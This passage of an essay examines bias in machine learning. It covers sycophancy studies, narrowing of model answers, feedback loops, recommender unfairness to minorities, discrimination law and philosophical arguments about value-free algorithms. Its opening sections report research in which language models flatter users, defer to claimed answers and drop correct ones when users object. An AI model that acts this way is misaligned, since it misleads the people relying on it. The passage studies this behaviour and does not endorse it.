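In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They gave 13 versions of small models multiple-choice questions, some preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Even models with no training in conversation moved towards the claimed answer, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user objected to an answer without offering a reason, these models largely kept it. Every version with further training gave up its answer more often than the model it was built from.

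They also found that counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right answer four times the probability of a wrong answer, B, and the user's claim multiplies the odds of B by five. The model switches to B. If later training makes the right answer 20 times as likely as B, the same claim no longer changes the answer, although it still multiplies the odds of B by five.

### Flattery in current models

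Models still flatter users. The final versions of Yang and colleagues' three small models scored between 74% and 87% on the advice test. Myra Cheng and colleagues, who designed that test, reported in 2025 that 11 models protected users' self-image an average of 45 percentage points more often than human advisers did. Some of this may be harmless, because the test also counts emotional support, which a distressed person may need.

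In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models on 3,298 messages that the model should have corrected or questioned, so that agreeing with the user was inappropriate. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Adding an earlier conversation also raised it, even if the conversation was with a different person, while adding a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The models were not retrained between these tests, so how much a model flatters depends on the text it is given as well as on its training.

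### A narrower range of answers

Preference training could also narrow the range of views a model expresses. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (*What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, 2026) used everyday questions with two reasonable answers that reflect different cultural values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each value, they trained the chat model Llama 3.1 towards one side. In some runs, every training label favoured that side. In others, they reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions to imitate raters who disagree.

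Under the strongest optimisation, the model favoured the majority's side on 92% of new questions when the labels were unanimous, 93% when they were split 75 to 25, and 70% when they were split 55 to 45. The minority labels in the 75 to 25 split therefore made almost no difference to which side the model favoured. Reward models trained on that split gave the majority's side the higher score on nearly every question, which helps explain the result.

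Each percentage is the share of questions on which the majority's side was the more likely answer. It doesn't measure how lopsided the answers were, because a model that gave the majority's side a 75% chance every time would score 100%. The result shows that the reward model learned a general rule from the majority and mostly failed to capture the dissent.

Training towards one side also made it harder for users to get the other side when they asked for it. In another experiment, the researchers trained models directly on one-sided answers, without a reward model. The share of multiple-choice questions on which Llama 3.1 could follow instructions to take either side fell from 88% to 0.9%. It could still usually argue for the other side in its own words, though less strongly. A little extra training in recognising which answer fitted which view raised the multiple-choice figure to 95%, but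 the model still favoured the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

Karouzos and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which a model's answers become less varied. They generated 16 answers to each question with different versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version lost 62% of the original model's variety during instruction tuning and only 4% during preference training. The Instruct version had lost 38% by the end of instruction tuning and lost another 23% during preference training. A third version skipped both stages, learned only from automatically scored tasks, and kept 93%.

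Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training with different data, so data clearly matter. But the comparison is imperfect, because Instruct's tuning began from the version of Think that had already lost its variety. Some of the loss was also desirable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers looked at correct answers alone.

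### Training on text that models wrote

Think's instruction tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Karouzos and colleagues consider this a likely reason for Think's large loss of variety. Training on model-written text is now common, and it creates another feedback loop, in which one model's output becomes the next model's training data.

Rare cases can vanish from such a loop by chance. If 1% of a model's stories have a deaf main character, a random sample of 200 stories has about a 13% chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 200). A model that learned about stories only from such a sample might never write one, and its successors would then have no examples to learn from. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Ilia Shumailov and others showing that rare cases gradually disappear when models train on earlier models' output.

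The loss can affect social groups. In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Sierra Wyllie, Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot used images to test chains of models that learned from their predecessors' outputs. They found that minority groups could lose representation and models could become less fair even when the first dataset was unbiased. Ze Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own continuations of American political news. Its political slant grew, even when the researchers prevented the general decline in quality that such training can cause.

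As with models that tag their own training data, a steady supply of human-written text can limit the drift. This helps less if people's own judgements have moved towards the model's.

### People who learn from a biased model

The psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested whether this happens in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They briefly showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. People answered "more sad" about 53% of the time, although that was the right answer for only half of the sets. A neural network trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

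To find out why, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on two artificial sets of labels, each 53% "more sad". In one set the labels were correct apart from this small bias, and the network reproduced the bias without enlarging it. In the other set the labels were random, and the network answered "more sad" every time. Because the faces gave it no information about the labels, it always chose the more common one, like the program that labelled every cook a woman. The same small bias in the data can therefore stay small or determine every answer, depending on how much other information the learner has.

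New participants then judged the faces, saw the answer from the network trained on human judgements, and had a chance to change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, compared with about one time in nine when the other answer came from a person. The share of their first judgements that were "more sad" also rose, from 50% before they interacted with the network to 56% afterwards. People who interacted with other people showed no such shift.

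Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text. When asked for a financial manager, it produced an image of a white man about 85% of the time. After people saw these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager about 38% of the time, up from about 32%.

Glickman and Sharot found that a network exaggerated people's bias and that people then absorbed some of the exaggeration. They did not train a second network on the judgements of the people the first had influenced, so their experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing through further rounds.

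## When is a statistical bias unfair or unlawful?

A recommender can be statistically biased without wronging anyone. Stinson imagines a reader who has rated only medieval Persian editions of ancient medical texts. The system still recommends the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, because almost any group of book buyers includes people who bought it. This is popularity bias, but the reader can scroll past the recommendation. To argue that such errors can amount to discrimination, Stinson has to show who tends to suffer from them.

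### From unusual tastes to disadvantaged groups

Her argument has four steps:

1. Popularity bias and training for average accuracy give worse results to people whose tastes or needs are far from typical.
2. Members of minorities are more often far from typical.
3. These biases therefore disadvantage minorities more than other people.
4. If the disadvantage is systematic and unfair, it is bias of moral import.

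The argument depends mostly on its second step. Stinson takes this step from Jutta Treviranus, who writes on inclusive design and observes that members of minorities are often literally at the margins of distributions of human traits. Blood oxygen monitors, one of Stinson's examples, often miss dangerously low oxygen levels in people with dark skin because manufacturers calibrated them on lighter skin. She also mentions Jewish users who get recommendations for Christmas films, and a hair salon owner, described by Safiya Noble, who struggled to get her business to appear in Yelp searches for "African American" or "relaxer". These cases show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

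The fourth step requires a moral judgement as well as a measurement. Friedman and Nissenbaum call discrimination unfair when a system denies someone an opportunity or a good on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Being shown a worse list of jobs or mortgages is a much more serious loss than being shown a slightly worse list of films.

Some invented numbers show how the first two steps combine. Suppose a recommender satisfies 80% of people with ordinary tastes and 50% of people with unusual ones, and that 10% of the majority and 30% of a minority have unusual tastes. The gap between the groups is then

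(30% − 10%) × (80% − 50%) = 6 percentage points

The system satisfies 77% of the majority and 71% of the minority. The gap disappears if unusual tastes are equally common in both groups, or if the system serves unusual tastes as well as ordinary ones. Researchers can check both conditions.

### Which users get worse recommendations?

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) found in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* that the usefulness of recommendations differed by age and gender in two datasets. The differences sometimes followed group size, but not always, so small groups do not necessarily get bad recommendations.

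Stinson herself helped to repeat the work with a different collaborative filtering method. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, used listening records from about 359,000 Last.fm users and the MovieLens film ratings, and checked how high the method ranked items they had held back. Recommendations were less useful for women than for men and grew steadily less useful with age. (The gender difference on Last.fm was significant on only one of their three measures.)

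They also tested the first step directly, by measuring how mainstream each person's taste was. A score of 8 means that at least 8% of the artists a person plays are each played by at least 8% of the other users. On MovieLens, people with more mainstream tastes got better recommendations, as Stinson's argument predicts. On Last.fm, people with the most mainstream and the most unusual tastes both got good recommendations, and those in between got the worst. Neophytou and colleagues suspect that this is because people play the same artists repeatedly, so a system can succeed by suggesting an artist the person already knows.

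The second step is less convincing for women. On Last.fm, 62% of women scored 8 or more for mainstream taste, compared with 54% of men, yet women got less useful recommendations. Unusual taste therefore can't explain the difference, but a shortage of data might. Only 11% of women were in the group that used the service most, compared with 16% of men, and usage predicted the quality of recommendations better than anything else in the study. For older listeners, both explanations are plausible, since people aged 34 and over used the service less than teenagers did and had less mainstream tastes.

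Popularity bias may affect women more than men. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that all but one of the personalised music algorithms it compared intensified popularity bias for women. A woman with fairly mainstream tastes can still receive recommendations that are more mainstream than she wants.

Neophytou and colleagues also found that users from countries with many people in the dataset got better recommendations. They found no such trend when they ranked countries by gross domestic product, a rough indicator of social marginalisation. Recommendation quality therefore depended on how common a group was in the data, which is different from how poor or powerless it was.

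### Children and popular songs

Children are a useful test because they are a small minority in the data and their tastes differ from adults'. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compares children with the largest age group in records of films, books and music. Children were less than 9% of users in each. The table gives the results for iALS, a collaborative filtering method. The popularity figure compares the items people chose with the most popular item in the dataset. The recommendation score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when items the person chose are near the top of the list.

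| Items | Popularity of children's choices | Popularity of main group's choices | Score for children | Score for main group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.263 | 0.282 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| Books | 0.057 | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| Music | 0.079 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

Compared with adults, children chose less popular films and got worse recommendations, but they chose more popular songs and got better recommendations. Both results fit the first step of Stinson's argument, but the music result contradicts the second, because children were the minority and yet were closer to the centre. The results for books fit less well, because children chose less popular books but their score was no worse (the difference in the table could be due to chance). However, the mix of genres they were offered matched their reading less closely than it did for adults.

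When Ungruh and colleagues trained the system only on children's records, its scores for children fell to 0.197 for films, 0.034 for books and 0.033 for music. Adults' records evidently contained information that helped the system serve children. But training on children alone also left far less data, and the researchers did not compare it with training on an equally small sample of all ages, so the adults' records may have helped mostly because there were so many of them.

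Together, these studies support a more modest argument than Stinson's. Groups with unusual tastes or few records tend to get worse recommendations, and some disadvantaged groups fit that description in some settings. The disadvantage could grow, because people who get poor recommendations may use a service less and so supply less data. Neophytou and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because their data did not track changes over time.

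### Women authors and musicians

A recommender can also be unfair to the people whose work it recommends. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (Ekstrand and Kluver, 2019) measured the share of books by women in readers' records and in the recommendations that four collaborative filtering methods produced from those records.

On the book site GoodReads, women had written 44.8% of the books in the average reader's record. Women's share of the recommended books ranged from 42.2% to 49.1%, depending on the method. On Amazon, the readers' average was 39.4% and the recommendations ranged from 36.5% to 40.1%. The method that recommended the most women on GoodReads recommended the fewest on Amazon. The choice of algorithm therefore affects women authors' exposure, but no single method in this comparison can be called the biased one.

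It is also hard to say which share would be fair. Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender is recorded. If 42% of the books a system recommends are by women, women are under-represented compared with what GoodReads users read but over-represented compared with what publishers have produced. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to name a correct figure. They could identify the author's gender for only about a third of the GoodReads books.

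Results for music look worse. The Independent's *Music recommendation algorithms increase gender gap by promoting fewer female artists* describes a 2021 study of about 330,000 listeners. A quarter of the artists they had played were women, but in the recommendations, the first woman appeared on average in seventh or eighth place. If every list were in random order and a quarter of its artists were women, the first woman would appear on average in fourth place.

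This comparison probably exaggerates the skew, because listeners differ. Suppose half get lists with 40% women and half get lists with 10%. The average share is still 25%, but the average wait is (2.5 + 10)/2, or just over six places. A system that copied each listener's habits exactly could therefore produce much of the delay.

### Local music

Results for music from small countries depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated a feedback loop with Last.fm records. Most of the recommenders they tested reduced the share of local artists, and in the long run users from countries with few listeners in the data, such as Finland, lost the most. Stinson's argument predicts this pattern.

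Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, give reasons for caution. They define the bias as

average of (local share of recommendations − local share of listening)

so a negative number means that the system favours foreign music. An earlier study of Last.fm had found that one algorithm, NeuMF, favoured foreign music and that another, ItemKNN, mostly favoured local music. Matrosova and colleagues repeated it with 30,000 users of the streaming service Deezer in France, Germany and Brazil. They found that the size and even the direction of the bias could change with the dataset, the number of songs recommended, random variation in training, and whether the system learned from one country or all of them.

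Last.fm attracts enthusiasts, and its Brazilian users played local music far less than Deezer's did. The share of local music also depends on how "local" is defined. Half of the French streams with a label were local when artists were classified by the country where they mainly work, but only 34% were when artists were classified by country of origin. A musician born in Belgium who made her career in Paris counts as French under the first definition and foreign under the second.

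Software can also be compared with human editors. According to the University of Melbourne's *Is Spotify’s AI ‘killing’ Australian music?*, AI-generated playlists for Australia were less likely than editors' playlists to include regionally specific music. As with the news sites, this comparison doesn't show whether the software distorts what people want.

### "Unusual taste is not a protected characteristic"

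Discrimination law covers grounds such as race, sex and religion, but not a taste for both death metal and musicals, another of Stinson's examples. A defender of recommenders could accept the first step and still argue that serving unusual tastes badly is no more discriminatory than a small bookshop choosing to stock bestsellers.

In the example of Toronto's alphabetical classes, the first letter of a surname isn't a protected characteristic either, but Stinson calls it a proxy for race because it is related to ethnicity. If taste is also related to religion or ethnicity, a system that neglects certain tastes will neglect certain groups, even without data on who belongs to them.

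In the invented example above, if the majority has 900 members and the minority 100, then 90 people in the majority and 30 in the minority have unusual tastes. A member of the minority is therefore three times as likely to be affected. Discrimination is judged by the rate in each group rather than the number of people, so the charge can hold even though three quarters of the people with unusual tastes belong to the majority.

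An experiment on YouTube shows how taste can stand in for gender. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 160 automated accounts. Half mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, which have largely male audiences, and half watched videos in the categories "Howto & Style" and "People & Blogs", which have more women viewers. All the accounts chose news and politics for 20% of their clicks. Over 150 rounds of recommendations, the two sets of accounts received political videos that differed in topic, ideological leaning and the political figures and groups they featured. A simple collaborative filtering model reproduced the differences.

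No real men or women took part in the experiment, and a woman who mainly watches gaming videos would have counted as male. The experiment shows that people's taste in entertainment can influence which politics they see. Real men and women would differ in the politics they see only to the extent that their viewing follows the stereotype.

The reply therefore works only where there is evidence linking the taste to the group. There is some evidence of this for older listeners. For women on Last.fm the link is reversed, so a complaint about their recommendations would have to rest on something else, such as the smaller amount of data they had supplied.

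Stinson also holds that stereotyping a viewer is wrong even if the guess is right, as when a recommender system suggests LGBTQ titles to someone who has watched a season of *RuPaul's Drag Race*. She draws on the philosopher Rima Basu's argument that racist beliefs can wrong people even when they are true. Better predictions would not resolve this complaint, which is separate from the one about worse service for people with unusual tastes.

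### Can a design be political or oppressive?

Stinson argues that an algorithm can give some groups worse results and that its design can also be political. She draws on Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that an artefact can have politics in two ways. Its makers may design it to settle a political issue, as with a program that draws electoral districts to give one party more seats. Or it may require certain political relationships, or at least be strongly compatible with them, whatever its makers intended.

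Stinson puts the goal of maximising average accuracy in the second category because it is strongly compatible with putting the majority's needs first. That is true, but the goal doesn't favour any particular group, and if women were 70% of a service's users it would tend to favour women. Many ordinary decisions also put the majority first, such as a bus company's choice to run most of its buses at rush hour. Towns still argue politically about bus timetables, because somebody has to decide how much service people who travel at night should get. Calling average accuracy political in that sense is reasonable, but it doesn't show that choosing it is wrong.

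"Oppressive" is a stronger word. Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner, whose account Stinson adopts, set three conditions for calling a thing oppressive. It must be biased in the same direction as an oppressive system in society, be a product of that system, and help support it through psychological or social influence.

Stinson applies these conditions to an imagined recommender that shows works by and for minorities less often than their ratings justify. Its developers are mostly middle-class white men with mainstream tastes, whose crayon boxes always included their own skin colour and whose exams never fell on their most important religious holiday. It doesn't occur to them that the system might fail people unlike themselves. Viewers who would have enjoyed these works never find them, so ratings stay low, sales are poor, and the creators can't raise money for their next project.

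Whether a system meets the first condition can be measured, and the studies of authors and musicians show that not all real systems do. The third is plausible wherever there is a feedback loop, because low exposure leads to low sales and fewer new works. The second is the hardest to establish. Average accuracy is a common objective partly because it is simple to calculate, and a more diverse team might well have chosen it too. Showing that the bias is a product of oppression would require evidence that different developers would have noticed the problem or cared more about fixing it. Stinson assumes this in her example but does not claim to have shown it for any actual recommender. She thinks the A-level grading model clearly met the first and third conditions and probably met the second.

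### Unequal results in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a practice that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact matters most for algorithms because a learning rule can produce unequal results that nobody intended. In a typical case, the plaintiffs show that a practice causes a disparity. The defendant can respond that the practice serves a legitimate need, but may still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

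The doctrine covers only certain areas, chiefly housing, employment and credit. A film service that gives women worse recommendations is probably not breaking these laws, but a similar system that decides who sees housing advertisements might be. In 2022 the Justice Department brought such a case against Meta, which settled by agreeing to change how it delivered housing ads.

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed new defences for landlords, lenders and insurers whose models produced unequal results. Stinson describes two. A company could point out that someone else made the model, that it was standard in the industry, and that the company used it for its intended purpose. Or it could have a neutral expert testify that the model's inputs were not proxies for protected characteristics and that the model predicted risk or some other valid objective.

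Stinson argues that collaborative filtering would pass this test because it is widely used, it predicts ratings, and its inputs need not be proxies for anything. Any test that looks mainly at inputs will miss bias that comes from the objective or the feedback loop. Such a test is also unreliable for finding proxies, since a long viewing history may reveal a viewer's sex even though no single video does.

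HUD's final rule of September 2020 dropped the proposed defences written specifically for algorithms, though it kept a narrower one for practices that predict an outcome. A federal court in Massachusetts suspended the rule the following month, just before it was due to take effect, and in 2023 HUD restored its 2013 standard.

The federal government has since turned against the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make its enforcement a low priority. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rule and leaving the question to the courts.

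An executive order or a change to HUD's rules can't repeal the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities*, that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and tenants and civil rights groups can bring them without HUD's help. But they have to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity, which is hard to do from outside a company. A federal agency that investigates complaints can make it much easier.

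### The European duty on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

This duty applies whether the bias began in the data or in the algorithm. A developer could not meet it by showing that the original training data were sound, the defence that LeCun's 2019 tweet would suggest.

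Its scope is narrow, however. "High-risk" includes systems for hiring, targeting job advertisements, credit scoring and marking exams, but not ordinary recommenders for films or music. The meaning of "continuing to learn" is less clear. A model that updates itself after every click plainly qualifies, but a company that retrains its model every few months and releases it as a new version might argue that each version is fixed, even though the feedback loop would be much the same.

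The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties to start applying to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In early 2026 the EU's legislators were still considering the proposal.

### "Agnostic" algorithms in the Supreme Court

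In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had aided and abetted the attack, partly because their algorithms had recommended the group's videos and posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched any content with the users most likely to view it. It also regarded them as part of the platforms' general infrastructure.

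The Court found that the algorithms were neutral in the sense that they applied the same rule to everything. It did not ask whether they added skew, as the equally agnostic system in the two-film example did. The ruling is therefore weak support for a general claim that recommenders are neutral. It concerned whether the companies had knowingly given substantial help to a terrorist attack, and a company that gave no such help could still disadvantage women or minorities.

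The Supreme Court relied on *Taamneh* again in 2025, when it threw out Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The case didn't involve recommendations, but the Court applied the same principle that a business doesn't aid a crime merely by supplying everyone on the same terms and failing to stop some customers from misusing what they buy.

Lower courts have disagreed about how to treat recommendations in other kinds of lawsuit. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a dangerous "challenge" from a video that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims over the video, because it considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression. In *M.P.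 v. Meta* (2025), the claim was that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. Another appeals court held that Section 230 did protect Facebook, because it considered sorting and arranging users' posts part of publishing them.

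## Could any learning algorithm be neutral, even in principle?

The Supreme Court called recommendation algorithms agnostic, meaning that they apply the same rule to all content. Several philosophers argue that no learning algorithm could be neutral in the stronger sense of involving no moral or political values. Their arguments should hold even for a learner with sound data, careful and well-meaning designers, and no feedback loops.

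In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm that helps make decisions about real people. She sets aside companies' choices about which problems to solve with machine learning, since everyone accepts that values influence those, and focuses on how a program gets from its data to a conclusion.

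### Why data are not enough

Johnson starts from underdetermination, the fact that data alone never determine which generalisation to draw. The numbers 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number is double the last, or with 14, if the gaps between them grow by two. Infinitely many other rules also fit. Further numbers would rule some of them out, but infinitely many would always remain. Learning algorithms therefore need an inductive bias to choose among them.

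Johnson traces the difficulty to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Past cases support predictions only if the future resembles the past, and anyone who argues that it will because it always has is assuming what they are trying to prove.

Few philosophers would dispute this part of the argument. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) makes a related case against the idea that machine learning lets scientists draw conclusions from data without theory. But an assumption need not be a moral or political value. A defender of neutrality can say that engineers should rely only on epistemic values, which help people find the truth. Thomas Kuhn's well-known 1977 list of these values consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

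Johnson's next premise is that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from moral and political ones. She draws two arguments for this from Helen Longino, a feminist philosopher of science.

One argument is about how people justify their choice of values. Kuhn's list favours theories that fit what scientists already accept. Longino instead favours novelty, arguing that many accepted theories have contributed to the oppression of women. Insisting on consistency helps to keep those theories in place, so on her view either choice has a political side. Johnson thinks engineers face similar choices. An engineer might prefer a simple formula to a flexible model that can treat different kinds of people differently. Justifying that preference will probably involve the program's purpose, which depends on social and political facts.

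The other argument is that an epistemic value can take on political content from its social setting. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping pill Ambien at the same dose for men and women. The trial researchers had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes, and two decades later women were found to be getting nearly twice as much as they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson describes the trial researchers' assumption as a commitment to simplicity. A theory with one kind of human body is simpler than a theory with two, but in a society that treats men as the standard case, that body will be male.

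The example is less decisive than Johnson suggests, because the assumption was also false. Researchers who cared only about the truth would have had good reason to test whether men and women process the drug differently. The case shows that a simplification that looks innocent can contain a political bias, but not that the two kinds of value are impossible to tell apart.

### The cost of a mistake

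Johnson also has an argument that works even if epistemic values are a separate kind of value. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong, a possibility philosophers call inductive risk, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, engineers should demand stronger evidence that a seat-belt buckle works than that a trouser-belt buckle does.

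Her example from machine learning is a program that distinguishes human shapes from other objects. An accuracy of 70% would be annoying but acceptable if the program switches on office lights, whereas a program that stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians should be close to perfect.

The costs also determine how a program should act on an uncertain prediction. Suppose it calculates a probability *p* that a shape is a person. Treating the shape as a person has the lower expected cost when

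*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If hitting a pedestrian and braking for a shadow are equally bad, the car should brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 50%. If hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad, it should brake when the probability is above 0.1%. Images alone can't determine how much worse one mistake is than the other, however many there are.

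Johnson applies the argument to COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that three reasonable standards of fairness generally conflict: a risk label should be equally reliable in each group, the groups should have equal rates of false positives, and they should have equal rates of false negatives. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

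| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later reoffend | 55 | 45 |
| High-risk label | 60, of whom 45 reoffend | 40, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 40, of whom 10 reoffend | 60, of whom 15 reoffend |
| False positives among those who don't reoffend | 15 of 45 (33%) | 10 of 55 (18%) |
| False negatives among those who do | 10 of 55 (18%) | 15 of 45 (33%) |

In both groups, 75% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 25% of those labeled low-risk. The labels are equally reliable, yet people who do not reoffend are nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in group A. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no algorithm can meet all of the standards. Choosing which standard to give up means weighing the harm of locking up someone who would not have reoffended against the harm of releasing someone who does.

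A program might avoid such decisions by reporting only probabilities. Philosophers usually credit this reply to Richard Jeffrey, who discussed it in 1956 as a way for scientists to avoid making value judgements. COMPAS's maker similarly says that the risk score is the first of five steps and that officials make the later decisions.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 70% is accepting the hypothesis that 70% is the right figure, and that hypothesis may be wrong too. Others answer that being 70% confident is a state of mind, not a decision to accept anything. Johnson leaves this question open. She argues that even if reporting probabilities is value-free, most programs go further and classify people or make decisions about them.

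That is true of many programs, but it concerns how people use algorithms, whereas Johnson asked what is possible in principle. If Jeffrey's reply works, a program that only reported probabilities would escape her argument from inductive risk. To show that such a program also involves moral or political values, she would then have to rely on her claim that these can't be separated from epistemic values.

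### The No Free Lunch theorem

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Ravit Dotan (2020) tries to reach a similar conclusion with mathematics. Critics can dismiss an example like Ambien by saying that values matter only in practical or politically loaded fields, or that the scientists involved fell short. A theorem about every possible learning algorithm would avoid both objections.

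According to the No Free Lunch theorem, all learning algorithms are equally accurate on unseen cases, averaged over every way the world could be. Suppose a university knows that two students passed and has to predict the results of two others. The table shows how many of the two predictions each rule would get right in each of the four possible outcomes.

| Rule | Both pass | Only the first passes | Only the second passes | Both fail | Average |
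|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the same as before (both pass) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predict the opposite (both fail) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predict that only the first passes | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensible rule does no better on average than the perverse one. More data would not change this, because even if a million students had already passed, the next two could still turn out in four ways, and each rule's average would still be 1.

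Dotan concludes that accuracy gives no reason to prefer one rule to another unless one assumes something about the world. She then argues that simplicity and the other epistemic values don't give a reason either. In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, her 2018 outline of the argument, she defines epistemic values as rules of thumb that are supposed to make a true theory more likely. If no rule is more accurate than another, simplicity doesn't make the truth more likely. She argues that the natural way to choose is then by non-epistemic values.

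The averages in the table give each of the four possibilities the same weight. Equal weighting is itself an assumption, because it implies that past results carry no information about future ones. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so all learners do equally badly in it.

Equal weights also give different answers depending on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we treat every possible number of passes among the four students, from zero to four, as equally likely. Once two students have passed, the chance that the next one passes is then 3/4, the same as the chance of drawing red from the urn after two reds. On average, the sensible rule now gets 1.5 predictions right and the perverse rule gets 0.5. There is no better reason to call one set of weights assumption-free than the other.

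A weaker version of the theorem avoids these problems. For every learning algorithm, there is a possible world where it does badly, just as every row of the table contains a zero. This is enough to show that learners need assumptions, but it leaves open whether those assumptions have to be moral or political.

### Reasons that are about truth

In *Values in Machine Learning* (revised December 2025), Tom Sterkenburg argues that Johnson and Dotan both move too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for moral or political values. He says engineers also have good epistemic reasons for what they do, and that these reasons don't turn out to be political on closer inspection. He doesn't defend the view that algorithms are value-free.

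Many assumptions are just beliefs about the subject being studied. Suppose a chemist finds that the crystals in one sample of a salt have a certain shape and concludes that the crystals in all samples do. The sample alone doesn't prove this, so the chemist is also relying on a belief that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form. That belief may be mistaken, but it is about crystals and doesn't seem political.

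If Hume was right, anyone who keeps asking what justifies the belief about crystals, and then what justifies that justification, will eventually run out of answers. But Sterkenburg points out that moral and political values can't supply the missing justification either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. So the lack of other reasons for the belief doesn't mean that values have taken their place.

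He also separates two parts of a learning algorithm. One is a general rule for learning, and the other is a set of assumptions about the particular subject. A common general rule is to take a collection of candidate models and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Learning theory provides a guarantee for this rule. In the simplest case, with *M* candidates and *n* randomly drawn records, the following is true at least 95% of the time:

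error of the chosen model ≤ error of the best candidate + 2 × √(ln(40*M*) / (2*n*))

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 records, the chosen model's error rate is at most 4.6 percentage points above the best candidate's. With a million candidates, the margin rises to 5.9 points. If the candidates include every possible rule for predicting an outcome from 20 yes-or-no facts, the margin is more than 1,200 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

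The guarantee holds for any population, as long as the records are a random sample of it. It gives engineers a reason to restrict the candidates that has nothing to do with politics or a taste for elegance. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) develops this into a qualified defence of simplicity, where simplicity is a property of the whole collection of candidates, not of any single model. This answers part of Dotan's argument, because a preference for simple collections provably helps with accuracy.

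But the guarantee only compares the chosen model with the best candidate, and all the candidates may be bad. Engineers have to know something about the subject to include a good one. The guarantee also covers only the average error and, like the earlier argument about unlimited data, assumes random sampling. Sterkenburg notes that theorists make this assumption partly because it is mathematically convenient, which is not a reason to think it is true.

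### Reading postcodes

To show how the two kinds of reason mix in practice, Sterkenburg examines an algorithm for reading handwritten digits. Yann LeCun and colleagues developed it in 1989, thirty years before LeCun wrote that learning algorithms are not biased. Their training images came from US postcodes on mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels, labelled from 0 to 9.

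LeCun and his colleagues designed the neural network around what they knew about recognising shapes:

- Small local features, such as the end of a stroke, help to identify a digit.
- A detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts.
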